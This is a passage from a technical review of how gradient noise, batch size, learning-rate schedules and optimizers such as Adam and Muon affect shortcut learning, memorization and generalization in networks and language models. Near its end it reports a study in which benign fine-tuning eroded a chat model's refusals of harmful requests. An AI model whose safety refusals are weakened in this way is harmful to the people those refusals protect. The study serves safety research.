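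Higher learning rates generally made networks rely less on the shortcut. On the coloured digits, the accuracy of ResNet18, an 18-layer network, ranged from 68.3% to 91.5% across learning rates from 0.001 to 0.25. On the double digits, the accuracy of a 50-layer network ranged from 42.0% to 95.7%. The effect was much smaller for a fully connected network on the coloured digits, whose accuracy ranged from 72.7% to 76.1%. A pretrained vision transformer was also fine-tuned on photographs of faces, with hair colour as the shortcut. Its accuracy on the group of images it handled worst ranged from 40.9% to 48.2%. The pattern also appeared when training continued until the training loss was below 0.00001, so too little training doesn't explain it.

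These are large changes in behaviour among networks that all fit the training data. But changing the learning rate at a fixed batch size changes both the noise scale and the length of each step, so the experiment doesn't show that noise is responsible. When Barsbey and colleagues varied the batch size instead, accuracy on the coloured digits covered almost the same range, 68.4% to 90.3%. Varying the momentum, which lets steps build on earlier ones, gave 68.4% to 91.2%. We would expect this if the noise scale mattered, because all three settings affect it. But smaller batches also mean more updates per pass through the data, and higher momentum makes the effective steps longer, so these experiments don't isolate the effect of noise either.

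Their own explanation doesn't need batch noise. Networks learn the easy shortcut first, so they initially misclassify the few training images that contradict it. A high learning rate makes the weights grow quickly, so the network becomes very confident, including about its mistakes. Suppose its score favours the shortcut's answer by 1. With cross-entropy, the loss is about 1.31 for an image that contradicts the shortcut and about 0.31 for one that agrees with it. If 2.5% of images contradict the shortcut, they contribute about 10% of the total loss. If the scores grow fivefold, the two losses become 5.0 and 0.007, and the same few images contribute 95% of the total, so the gradient strongly favours reducing the network's reliance on the shortcut.

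Two findings support this account. First, the peak share of the loss that came from contradicting images during training correlated strongly with final test accuracy. Second, when ResNet18 was trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 images at a high learning rate that was later reduced, the first 1,000 steps provided almost all of the benefit. Slow drift along a valley of good solutions would probably take longer. A more decisive test would raise the learning rate and the batch size together, which lengthens the steps without raising the noise scale.

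The settings that increase noise favoured the intended feature here, although under the theory of stochastic collapse, strong noise might have preserved a strong shortcut and destroyed a weaker useful feature. This result probably depends on the training data containing some images that contradict the shortcut. If the data contain no such counterexamples, as was the case for the agent that learned to follow the bot among the spheres, the proposed mechanism has nothing to amplify.

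### Mislabelled images

A mislabelled image also contradicts the pattern in the rest of the data, but the network does better if it doesn't fit that image. The loss penalizes errors on useful exceptions and wrong labels in the same way. If confident mistakes make high learning rates effective against shortcuts, they should also increase the pressure to memorize wrong labels.

The available experiments mostly measure how well a network performs after it has memorized wrong labels. In Wang and colleagues' clothing task, where some labels were random, both the large-batch and small-batch networks fitted every training label. Small batches improved test accuracy by half a point, and clipped heavy-tailed noise added just under one more point. The noise therefore slightly reduced the damage that memorized wrong labels did to test accuracy.

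Random labels had a much larger effect on how closely SGD matched random sampling. Mingard and colleagues randomized 20% of the MNIST training labels and again trained networks until they fitted all the labels. Average test error was 13.4% for SGD but 5.8% for random sampling. The functions that both methods found made up 99.3% of the probability under random sampling but only 24.3% under SGD, down from 97.7% with correct labels. Mingard and colleagues attribute the difference to a weaker preference for any particular function when some labels are random, which leaves more room for other influences on training. The experiment doesn't separate gradient noise from other such influences, including the update rule and stopping at the first perfect fit.

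Neither experiment shows whether noise makes a network less likely to memorize wrong labels, because training continued until no errors remained. To find out, experimenters would need to stop runs with different noise levels at the same accuracy on the correctly labelled images, then count how many wrong labels each network had learned.

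## Language-model pretraining, where most data are seen once

In most of the image-classifier experiments, the network trained on the same images many times. Noise could improve test accuracy by steering the network away from solutions that fit little beyond those images. Developers usually pretrain a language model on each text about once, so this benefit may disappear.

The two cases differ in what the batch gradient estimates. Write $L(\theta)$ for the expected loss, the average over everything the source of the data could produce. If each batch is a fresh random sample from that source, then at every step

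$$\mathbb{E}[g_B] = \nabla L(\theta).$$

When training reuses examples, the batch gradient averages to the gradient of the loss on the training set. Suppose four training examples have the labels 0, 4, 2 and 2, and come from a source whose labels average 2.5. Repeated passes over them lead to a prediction of 2, while fresh examples from the source lead towards 2.5.

Fresh data leave no fixed training set to overfit, but noise might still affect which of the loss's many valleys training enters.

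### One pass against many

Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, compared the two cases directly, using three networks:

| Network | One-pass data | Many-pass data |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-5m, 5 million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10 | 50,000 of those images |
| ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network | ImageNet, 10 passes with random crops and flips | a tenth of ImageNet |
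| GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million parameters | C4, a large collection of web text | about 100 million tokens of C4 |

The ImageNet runs only imitate one-pass training, since the network saw altered copies of the same photographs.

In the many-pass runs, large batches were ahead at first but plateaued at a higher test loss than small batches. In the one-pass runs, larger batches had lower loss after any given number of updates.

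These comparisons count updates, so the large-batch runs processed more data. When Vyas and colleagues plotted the CIFAR-5m results by number of examples instead, the larger-batch runs did worse because they made fewer updates. Vyas and colleagues conclude that small batches save computation in one-pass training but don't lead to better solutions. The absence of overfitting isn't enough to establish this, because other forms of regularization can still help in one-pass training. A small amount of weight decay, for example, lowered the test loss on CIFAR-5m.

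### The golden-path hypothesis

Large batches did better in the one-pass runs, perhaps because they led to a different and better region, or perhaps because all the runs followed roughly the same path and noise held some of them back. Vyas and colleagues call the second possibility the golden-path hypothesis, which says that SGD takes noisy steps along the path that noiseless gradient descent would follow.

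To test it, they lowered the gradient noise partway through training by increasing the batch size. They trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 sequences, then switched to batches of 512 after 2,880 steps (60% of the run), leaving the learning rate unchanged. The loss dropped sharply, then followed the curve of a model trained with batches of 512 from the start, shifted to later steps. The earlier noise had slowed training but had not led the model to a worse solution. When they switched from large batches to small ones, the loss rose sharply and then followed the small-batch curve.

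Two models can have the same loss and still make different predictions, so the researchers also measured the total variation distance between the models' outputs, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If one model gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and another gives each 0.5, the distance is 0.2. Soon after the switch, the formerly noisy model was about as far from a low-noise model with the same loss as two low-noise models with different seeds were from each other. Before the switch, it was further away. The same pattern appeared on CIFAR-5m, including when all the runs began from the same initial parameters.

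This is the best direct evidence on noise in one-pass training, and it suggests that a noisy period has little lasting effect on typical predictions. The result applies well to finished language models because lowering the learning rate, as is usual, also reduces the noise late in pretraining.

However, the comparison uses the distance between seeds as its standard, so it could miss a consistent shift smaller than that distance. Different seeds can also produce models that behave differently under unfamiliar conditions, as D'Amour and colleagues found, and the test data came from the same source as the training data. Suppose some kind of request accounts for one token in a million, and two models give the harmless continuation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. This disagreement changes the average loss by about 0.000002 and the average distance by less than that. Both changes are too small to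 detect, although the models would act very differently on such a request.

The theoretical support is also narrow. Vyas and colleagues prove that on a quadratic bowl, the average position of SGD is the same as that of noiseless gradient descent, and noise only raises the expected loss. Their proof assumes noise of constant size in every direction, so it doesn't cover the mechanisms by which noise can select solutions, such as the dying weight, which depend on noise that changes with the parameters.

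### Equal pretraining loss, different models

Liu and colleagues studied language models that had almost reached the lowest possible loss. They generated text from artificial grammars, so they could calculate that minimum exactly, then tested how well a simple classifier could recover hidden grammatical categories from each model's internal representations. On one such task, the classifier was 89.9% accurate with a normally trained transformer, whose pretraining loss was 3.204. It was only 83.1% accurate with a transformer that had a loss of 3.206 but was trained with an added objective designed to harm performance on these tasks. It was only 71.2% accurate with a lookup table that gave the exactly correct probabilities and so had the lowest possible loss, 3.196.

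The flatter models did better. On another of these tasks, the normal transformer had a Hessian trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the sabotaged one had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. Liu and colleagues also prove that SGD noise can produce this flatness. Once a language model predicts the true probabilities, the noise persists and the Fisher argument holds exactly, so the noise covariance equals the Hessian. The parameters then drift along the set of minima towards a smaller Hessian trace, as they do with deliberately added label noise. The number of steps needed to drift a given distance is proportional to $B/\eta^2$, so at a fixed learning rate, batches eight times as large require eight times as many steps.

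This is compatible with the golden-path results. All models on that valley floor make identical predictions on text from the pretraining source, so the total variation distance between those predictions is zero. The models can differ only in their internal representations and in their outputs on other inputs.

One of Liu and colleagues' examples shows why that could matter. A model has to fill in one hidden bracket in a balanced string of brackets. It can count left brackets against right ones, or combine many random features that happen to give the right answer. Both solutions are perfect on balanced strings. The flattest solution is the one that counts. Retraining only its output layer on a few examples lets it also measure the imbalance in unbalanced strings.

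The theorem requires a very small learning rate and a model that has already reached the minimum loss, and large language models have not reached it. The experiments used AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and only one batch size, 4,096. They therefore show that models with equal loss can differ, but not that gradient noise caused the difference.

A more realistic case is *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which changes the update rule. It splits each large batch into small ones, takes a short trial step on each in turn, and passes the total movement to AdamW in place of the gradient. This favours parameters at which the gradients of different batches point in similar directions. With 3 billion parameters, the Nexus model had almost the same pretraining loss as the ordinary AdamW model (1.602 and 1.606), but it solved 59% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics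 questions, while the AdamW model solved 44%. However, Nexus scored 3.2 points lower on a set of graduate-level science questions, and with 1 billion parameters its gain on GSM8K was only 2 points.

Ordinary choices of settings seem to matter less. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a close correspondence between loss and capability, in which models pretrained on the same data to equal loss tend to have equal capabilities despite different hyperparameters and architectures. Nexus shows that a procedure designed to break this correspondence can do so, but not that changing the batch size would break it.

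### Batch size and repeated text

In most recent work on ordinary pretraining, batch size affects efficiency more than the final model. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, started with small batches and enlarged them during training. This took 43% fewer updates than using small batches throughout and ended with a loss 0.005 lower, with similar performance on other tasks. A run with large batches from the start ended with the worst loss, but it also made 75% fewer updates than the small-batch run.

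*Latent Taxonomies* (2026) studied how far language models extend newly learned properties to other members of a category, which is closer to behaviour. When a 160-million-parameter model was pretrained further, memorization was strongest, generalization within a category was weaker, and generalization across categories was weakest, whether batches held 32 or 1,024 sequences. Batch size did change the sizes of these effects.

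However, developers are running short of good new text and increasingly repeat what they have. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) found that repeated text was nearly as useful as fresh text for up to about five passes. With more passes, models can overfit severely. In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026), models trained on only 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text reached their best validation loss after about five passes. By 32 passes, the loss had risen by 2.7 to 2.8, so the typical probability they gave the correct next token had fallen by a factor of about 16.

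Batch size matters again when data are repeated many times. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models repeatedly on a pool of 1 billion tokens, tuning the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes for each batch size. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the best validation loss was 2.977 with batches of 64 sequences and 3.124 with batches of 512. Late in training, the large-batch run had the lower training loss but the higher validation loss, so its higher validation loss was not simply due to a poorer fit to the training data. Changing the sample of text moved the validation loss by only a few thousandths.

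Min thinks that noise from small batches probably reduces overfitting. The results only partly fit that explanation, because batches of 16 overfitted more than batches of 64. Min attributes this to the many additional updates made with the smaller batches. Shuffling the documents into new sequences on every pass closed part of the gap between large and small batches, lowering the large-batch loss to 3.064. Min also tried adding artificial noise to large batches, which would have been the most direct test, but the gradients kept spiking and training never became stable.

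### Learning-rate schedules and later fine-tuning

Pretraining settings can also affect how a model responds to further training. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, kept the learning rate constant after an initial warm-up instead of lowering it. Their 8-billion-parameter model had a validation loss 0.127 higher than the best model trained with a falling learning rate, but after fine-tuning on instructions and answers, it scored 1.1 points higher on average than the best of those models. The advantage at 1 billion parameters was only 0.3 points.

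They favour the explanation that lowering the learning rate leads to sharper minima, where later changes to the parameters do more damage. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found a similar pattern in published checkpoints. In two models whose learning rate stayed constant for most of pretraining, sharpness was steady at first and rose quickly once the rate began to fall. From that point, fine-tuning also erased more of one model's general abilities. They note that this evidence is correlational.

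Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested the idea by pretraining models with an optimizer that computes each gradient after a small step that increases the loss, which penalizes sharp minima. When a 60-million-parameter model pretrained this way was fine-tuned on computer code, its pretraining loss rose by 0.1, compared with 0.5 for a model pretrained with AdamW that learned the code equally well. The advantage remained when the models compared had the same pretraining loss. Higher peak learning rates and shorter final learning-rate decays also reduced forgetting, even when they made the pretraining loss worse.

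These effects may have little to do with gradient noise. In full-batch gradient descent, curvature tends to rise until it reaches the stability limit of about $2/\eta$, so a lower learning rate permits sharper minima even without noise. Lowering the learning rate also reduces the noise scale, so changing the schedule alone can't separate the effect of the stability limit from that of the noise. An experimenter could instead reduce the noise by raising the batch size at a constant learning rate and see whether sharpness still rises.

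### Memorized passages

Even one-pass training repeats some text, because popular texts appear in many places. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, reproduced this by placing book passages between 1 and 128 times in a training set of 83 billion tokens. They trained models with batches of 0.5 to 2 million tokens, which meant roughly 166,000 updates with the smallest batches and 41,000 with the largest.

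Smaller batches modestly reduced word-for-word recall, mainly of passages that appeared more than 32 times. The large-batch models were worse at predicting text overall, so their greater recall didn't come from having learned more in general. But the number of updates changed along with the noise, and either could have caused the difference.

Other factors had much larger effects. Given the first 50 tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model reproduced the next 8,000 tokens perfectly for 248 of the 500 passages it had seen 128 times. The 1-billion-parameter model produced no perfect copies of that length. Changing the training objective can have an even larger effect. *Apertus* (2025), which describes a family of open language models, left selected tokens out of the loss so that the model never trained on a complete passage. Recall stayed at the level expected for unfamiliar text, even after 128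 exposures.

### Dispositions from pretraining and the return to many passes

If the golden-path results hold for larger models, changing only the batch size should have little effect on a pretrained model's common dispositions, such as how it usually continues an argument or answers a question. The data determine these dispositions, and training on fresh text keeps correcting departures from them. Dispositions that show up only in rare or unfamiliar situations get much less correction, and none of these experiments measured them. The schedule could have a more indirect effect, by changing how much of what a model learned in pretraining it retains after later training. So far, the evidence for this concerns abilities and pretraining loss rather than values.

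Unlike pretraining, fine-tuning often makes several passes over a few thousand examples, so the model can memorize them. *FictionalQA* (2025) demonstrates this with invented documents mixed into ordinary web text. Models soon reproduced the endings of the documents they had trained on, but almost never those of held-out documents. Validation loss fell and then rose. A few thousand examples also leave much of the model's behaviour undetermined.

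Models fine-tuned to the same loss can still differ in other ways, depending on how they were trained. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models with about 1 billion parameters each on conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, using a range of learning rates. At the same training loss, models trained with higher learning rates had lost more of their general abilities, and their internal representations had moved further from those of the original model. A higher learning rate means longer steps as well as more noise, so this result doesn't show whether noise caused the differences.

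## Experiments that change the optimizer

Changing the optimizer changes the direction of the steps as well as their length, while changing SGD's learning rate changes only their length. Two optimizers can therefore produce different networks even from identical, noise-free gradients.

### One gradient, three steps

The weights of a network layer form a matrix, and so does their gradient. Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and the gradient $G$ has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). A singular value decomposition, $G = USV^\top$, separates a matrix into independent patterns and gives the strength of each, called its singular value. This gradient combines a pattern of strength 4, which acts on the sum of the two inputs, with a pattern of strength 2, which acts on their difference. SGD, a simplified Adam and Muon each subtract the learning rate times a different matrix from the weights:

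$$\text{SGD: }\begin{pmatrix}3&1\\1&3\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{Adam (sign): }\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad \text{Muon: }\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

SGD uses the gradient itself, so its update keeps the singular values 4 and 2. Adam divides a running average of each entry's gradient by the square root of a running average of its square. Kunstner, Chen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* that without the averaging, an entry $g$ becomes $g/\sqrt{g^2}$, which is its sign. Here the sign update is a matrix of ones, with singular values 2 and 0, so it changes how the layer responds to the sum of its inputs but not to their difference.

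Muon uses $UV^\top$, which sets every nonzero singular value to 1. Here that gives the identity matrix, which changes both patterns equally. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) describes the full algorithm, which applies this step to the gradient with momentum and approximates $UV^\top$ because an exact decomposition at every step would take too long.

The sign update also depends on which coordinates we use for the layer. If we use the suitably scaled sum and difference of the inputs, and do the same for the outputs, the gradient becomes a diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 2, and its signs form the identity matrix. SGD and Muon would change the layer in the same way in either set of coordinates.

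These differences can all arise without noise. Noise enters because each step uses only a batch's estimate of $G$. SGD's step is proportional to that estimate, so errors with a mean of zero cancel on average, but with Muon they may not. Suppose noise changes the strength of the weaker pattern from 2 to 5 on half the batches and to −1, pointing backwards, on the other half. The average gradient is still $G$. But without momentum, Muon takes a full step forwards in that pattern on half the batches and a full step backwards on the rest, so its average step in that pattern is zero.

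With Adam, noise shortens the average step. If a parameter's true gradient is 1 and its noise has a standard deviation of 3, its squared gradient averages 10, and the average step is about $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32, times the noise-free step. A batch nine times as large raises this to 0.71. Batch size therefore changes the effective update rule as well as the noise.

### Heavy-tailed noise as an explanation of Adam's advantage

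Adam usually trains transformers much faster than SGD. In 2020, J. Zhang and colleagues proposed that heavy-tailed gradient noise causes this gap. They found that the errors in batch gradients had heavier tails in language transformers than in image classifiers, and argued that occasional huge errors disrupt SGD more than Adam. If so, the gap should shrink as larger batches reduce the noise.

Kunstner and colleagues tested whether gradient noise explains the gap between Adam and SGD by raising the batch size in stages, by a factor of about four each time, until each batch was the whole training set. They used two image tasks and three language tasks, with transformers for the language tasks, and tuned the learning rate separately for every optimizer and batch size. On the language tasks, the gap persisted and usually grew. Larger batches let Adam make more progress per update, while SGD followed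 nearly the same path at every batch size. To compare runs after similar numbers of updates, they had to stop the smallest-batch runs after one pass through the data, but longer runs showed the same pattern.

The next experiments used two rules simpler than Adam. Sign descent was sometimes worse than SGD with small batches, but with the full training set and momentum it closed most of the gap to Adam. Rescaling the gradient to a fixed length, without changing its direction, helped less at full batch, so the direction of the sign update seems to matter as well as its controlled length. Heavy-tailed noise might still describe training with small batches, but it can't explain an advantage over SGD that remains when there is no batch noise.

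More gradient noise, from smaller batches, can remove Adam's advantage over SGD. In *Is your batch size the problem?*, Srećković, Geiping and Orvieto (2025) trained a language model with 160 million parameters on 1.3 billion tokens, with carefully tuned momentum and learning rates. SGD with momentum matched Adam at a batch size of 64 sequences but fell behind at 256 and further behind at 1,024. The largest batches allowed a sixteenth as many updates as the smallest, and SGD closed much of the gap when it had more steps. With batches of 8 or 16, SGD finished ahead of Adam on models with 410 million and 1 billion parameters, after 500,000 and 850,000 steps.

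A better-supported explanation for Adam's advantage over SGD is that SGD learns rare words slowly, and these words together make up much of any text. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* (2024) uses "heavy-tailed" to describe word frequencies, not noise. Giving image datasets the same imbalance between common and rare classes also slowed SGD, even on networks where SGD normally performs almost as well as Adam. The paper doesn't claim that imbalance is the only cause.

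Yadav, Xie and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefit of SignGD*, reduced the problem to a model that learns only how often each token occurs. It has one adjustable score per token, and the gradient for each score is the predicted frequency minus the true frequency. Suppose there are 10,000 tokens, the $k$th most common has a frequency proportional to $1/k$, and the model starts by predicting them all equally. The gradient for the most common token is then about 1,100 times as large as for the rarest. Full-batch gradient descent changes their scores in that proportion, while sign descent changes both by the same amount. Yadav and colleagues prove that the number of steps gradient descent needs grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size, whereas their bound for sign descent grows only with the square of the logarithm of that size. They leave Adam's advantage in this model as an open problem.

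Srećković and colleagues found that no existing explanation, including this one, directly accounts for SGD's success with small batches. Still, after the same number of steps, a language model trained with Adam may do better than one trained with SGD on anything involving rare words, simply because it has learned more.

### Richer features under Adam

Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked whether Adam and SGD also lead networks to use different features in *The Rich and the Simple*. In their theoretical model, one class of points forms two clusters, at the upper right and lower right of a plane, and the other forms one cluster on the left. A vertical line separates the classes fairly well, but the best boundary bends around the left cluster. They proved that a two-layer network trained by gradient descent learns the vertical line, which uses only the horizontal coordinate, while one trained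 by sign descent learns a bent boundary that uses both coordinates.

The reason is the same as in the matrix example. The vertical coordinate provides a weaker gradient, so gradient descent turns the neurons towards the horizontal one, while sign descent takes equal steps in both. The proof uses the average gradient over the whole data source, so it involves no gradient noise. In a finite-sample version, Adam's test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points higher at a comparable training loss.

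The difference was much larger when the simple feature was a shortcut. In one test, handwritten zeros had a red patch in the corner, and ones and twos had a green patch. After the researchers swapped the colours, a network trained with Adam classified 86% of test images correctly, against 66.6% for SGD. Another dataset placed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. The vehicle always determined the label, and the digit agreed with it 95% of the time. On each network's worst combination of digit and vehicle, accuracy was 14.2% with Adam and 0.8% with SGD, so both networks relied heavily on the digit. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data raised accuracy to 84.7% and 71.0%, so the Adam-trained network had learned more about vehicles than it had used in its predictions.

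The best-controlled comparison used strings of 50 binary inputs, where a shortcut depended on one input and the true label depended on eight. At the lowest training loss that both optimizers reached, test accuracy was 97.9% with Adam and 89.6% with SGD. Because the losses were matched, it is unlikely that SGD had just learned less. In the image tests, the learning rate may explain part of the gap, since raising the learning rate alone made networks rely less on colour in Barsbey and colleagues' digit task.

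### Muon and the order of learning

Muon goes further than Adam in treating patterns equally. Dragutinović and colleagues compare it with gradient descent in a two-layer linear network that starts with tiny weights. Gradient descent learns patterns one at a time, and a pattern of strength $s$ takes a time proportional to $1/s$. With an exact, momentum-free version of Muon, every pattern's learned strength follows

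$$\sigma(t) = \min(t^2, s).$$

When a network learns two patterns, of strengths 4 and 1, gradient descent learns the stronger one in a quarter of the time, so for a while the network uses only that pattern. Under the simplified Muon, both patterns reach strength 1 at time 1. The weaker one is then fully learned, while the stronger one keeps growing until time 2. Muon therefore lacks the simplicity bias that makes gradient descent learn patterns one at a time. These results also concern noise-free training.

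To test how the choice between SGD and Muon affects shortcuts, researchers added a single lit pixel to each MNIST training image, in a position that revealed the label. The digit and the pixel each predicted every training label. They trained a convolutional network with each optimizer, using batches of 64, and tested it on images without the pixel and on images where the pixel indicated the wrong digit. SGD-trained networks relied on the digit alone for much longer than Muon-trained networks, which eventually followed the pixel more often than the digit when the two disagreed.

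SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on images without the pixel when the pixel was dim, but Muon did better when it was bright enough. Peak accuracy overstates how well either optimizer would do in practice, because a developer without a test on pixel-free images wouldn't know when to stop training.

### Which feature was the simple one

Less simplicity bias helped in Vasudeva and colleagues' experiments but hurt in one version of the pixel experiment. These results are consistent once we identify which feature SGD favours in each.

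| Training images | Feature SGD favours | Intended feature | Better optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit with coloured patch | Patch | Digit | Adam |
| Digit above car or truck | Digit | Vehicle | Adam |
| Digit with dim pixel | Digit | Digit | SGD |
| Digit with bright pixel | Pixel | Digit | Muon |

SGD's bias helps when the intended feature dominates and hurts when the shortcut does. The difference between Adam and Muon doesn't explain the conflict, since SGD also outperformed Adam in the pixel experiment.

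A "simple" feature here is roughly one that is strong enough in the data for this network to learn early. When the pixel was dim, the network trained with SGD learned the shape of a handwritten 7 first, even though one pixel is far easier to describe.

Simplicity bias can also help a network find a rule that several tasks share. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network on a task with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, where every pairing used the same underlying mapping. The training data covered only 14 of the 49 possible pairings. SGD and the simplified Muon both fitted those 14 perfectly. The SGD-trained network also gave correct answers on the remaining 35, but the Muon-trained network had largely memorized each training pairing separately.

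A small transformer showed a similar difference when it learned to count around a circle of eight numbers. Training included steps of 1, 2 and 3 forwards and of 1 and 3 backwards, but not 2 backwards. The transformer handled steps of 2 backwards almost as well as steps of 2 forwards after training with SGD, but handled them poorly after training with Muon. These results show that Muon can miss a shared rule, but they give little idea of how often it does so in practice, because the tasks are tiny and were chosen to reward learning such a rule.

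### Memorized text and learned facts

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, found signs of the same weakness in fine-tuning. They pretrained two copies of GPT-2-small, one with Muon and one with AdamW. The Muon copy started with a clear advantage on a set of mathematics problems, with a loss of 3.20 against 3.51. They then fine-tuned each copy on those problems with the same optimizer they had used to pretrain it. The Muon copy had a slightly worse trade-off between learning mathematics and retaining what it had learned in pretraining, but it kept its advantage on general instructions.

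They suspected that Muon encourages a model to memorize examples before it has learned their patterns. To test this, they trained models on a mixture of ordinary text and text with its tokens shuffled, which a model can learn only by memorizing. Given 128 tokens from a training sequence, the Muon-trained model produced the correct next token for 65.0% of the shuffled sequences, compared with 55.8% for AdamW and 32.9% for SGD. On ordinary text the ranking reversed, with 88.9% for Muon, 90.1% for AdamW and 93.4% for SGD.

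The optimizers reached different training losses (1.14 for Muon, 1.44 for AdamW and 2.31 for SGD), so Muon may have recalled shuffled text better partly because it fit the data more closely. But a closer fit can't explain why Muon did worse on ordinary text. The optimizers also differed in how much of their progress came from each kind of text.

Equal treatment of patterns is more useful when the task is to learn facts. In *Muon Learns Facts Better*, Li, Di and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified transformer that has to combine a subject and a relation, such as France and "capital", into an answer. Every fact is equally common, but there are more subjects than relations, so each subject appears less often than each relation. Gradient descent therefore learns the relations first. For a while, the model may give another country's capital when asked for the capital of France.

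Under gradient descent, learning $S$ subjects takes roughly $\sqrt{S/R}$ times as long as learning $R$ relations, or about twice as long for 64 subjects and 16 relations. Under the simplified Muon, the two take about the same time. Sign descent can learn them together, relations long before subjects, or subjects first, depending on the vectors that represent the tokens, which is the same dependence on coordinates as in the matrix example. All three results assume noise-free training in infinitely small steps. They describe when a model learns each part, so the differences could disappear after enough training.

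Li and colleagues see no contradiction between their results and Muon's failures on shared rules. Their model has to recall facts from the same source as its training data, which requires both the subject and the relation, whereas the circle-counting transformer had to extend a rule to a case absent from its training data.

### Equal errors, different forecasts

In most of these experiments, one optimizer did better on the relevant test. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) instead studied a task on which ordinary test scores barely distinguish the optimizers. They trained four kinds of network with SGD, Adam and Muon to predict the next day's volatility (the size of price movements) for large American companies. The twelve combinations of network and optimizer form 66 pairs, and only 7 of these pairs showed a statistically significant difference in average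 error.

To see whether the forecasts themselves differed, they retrained each kind of network from three shared sets of initial weights, using the same batches in the same order for every optimizer. In 11 of 12 comparisons, changing the optimizer changed the forecasts 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as repeating a run with the same optimizer did. The exception was the comparison between Adam and Muon on a transformer. Across these comparisons, the forecasts differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, although the size of that error differed by less than 0.7%.

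These differences can affect decisions. When the researchers used the forecasts to sort shares into portfolios, the portfolios from two fully connected networks had nearly the same return relative to risk before costs (Sharpe ratios of 0.420 and 0.411). But one required replacing 16.3% of its holdings each day and the other 10.5%, so the first would cost more to run.

The runs used the same batches and initial weights, so a different random draw can't explain the result. However, each optimizer had its own tuned learning rate and weight decay, so the experiment compares complete training recipes rather than the optimizers alone.

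Another test suggests that step size itself matters. The researchers continued training a fully connected network from an SGD checkpoint. Its largest curvature stayed level at the original learning rate but rose from about 29 to 85 at a rate ten times lower. The rise fits the stability limit on curvature better than noise that only moves the parameters around a fixed minimum, because smaller steps would then leave the curvature unchanged.

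### Choosing an optimizer for its solutions

Pascanu and colleagues argue that researchers should choose and design optimizers partly for the kind of solution they produce, even if training is somewhat slower. The architecture determines which functions a network can represent, and the optimizer helps determine which of those training can reach. Besides SGD, Adam and Muon, the options include zeroth-order optimizers and evolution strategies, which compare results at randomly perturbed parameters instead of computing a gradient.

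The main example is Shampoo, an optimizer that accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. In one test, small networks learned three versions of MNIST in turn, each with its pixels in a different fixed order. Starting from the same initial weights, the network trained with Shampoo forgot less of the earlier versions than those trained with SGD or AdamW, and its internal representations occupied fewer dimensions. In another test, networks learned the digits two at a time. The network trained with Adam was accurate only on the last pair, even with a lower learning rate, while the one trained with Shampoo still recognized some earlier digits.

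They also describe an optimizer designed to produce sparse networks. It multiplies each weight's step by a power of the weight's own size. With a power of 1, a weight of 0.01 moves a hundredth as far as a weight of 1 with the same gradient. Small weights therefore tend to stay small, and a developer can remove many of them after training with little loss of accuracy. Training is slower and needs more careful tuning, but they consider the sparsity worth it.

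Pascanu and colleagues discuss two objections. The first is that a developer could build the same bias into the model instead. The sparse optimizer, for instance, began as a method that expressed each weight as a power of another parameter. They accept this but say that changing the optimizer is sometimes easier, and may be the only option when someone else has already pretrained the model. The second is that networks should learn what they need from data rather than rely on biases chosen by hand. They reply that every training procedure has biases anyway, so it is better to understand them and choose them deliberately.

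The experiments on shortcuts raise a harder problem for the proposal, because the better optimizer depends on which feature dominates the data. A developer who knew which feature that was might do better to correct the data directly. SGD's simplicity bias may be attractive, but in language-model training it kept up with Adam only with small batches and a great many steps, which can make training slow. Dragutinović and colleagues also acknowledge that instabilities still prevent researchers from training large models with SGD.

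Choosing an optimizer for its effects is more practical in fine-tuning, because runs are short and the architecture is already fixed, but those effects depend partly on which optimizer was used in pretraining. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-2 models forgot least, for a given amount of learning, when fine-tuning used the same optimizer as pretraining, whether that was AdamW or Muon. AdamW also gave the best trade-off when they fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, which its developers had pretrained with AdamW. A fine-tuning experiment that compares optimizers on a single pretrained model may therefore measure how well each optimizer suits that model as much as any general bias it has.

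## Fine-tuning experiments on refusal and broad misalignment

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning can weaken refusal even when the new data are harmless. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo gave seriously harmful answers to 1.8% of test requests before fine-tuning and to 31.8% after one pass through Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions with answers. With harmless data, higher learning rates and smaller batches weakened refusal more. Both settings increase gradient noise, so noise is a possible cause, but a higher learning rate also makes each step longer, and smaller batches add steps to each pass.

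### Harmless data and lost refusals

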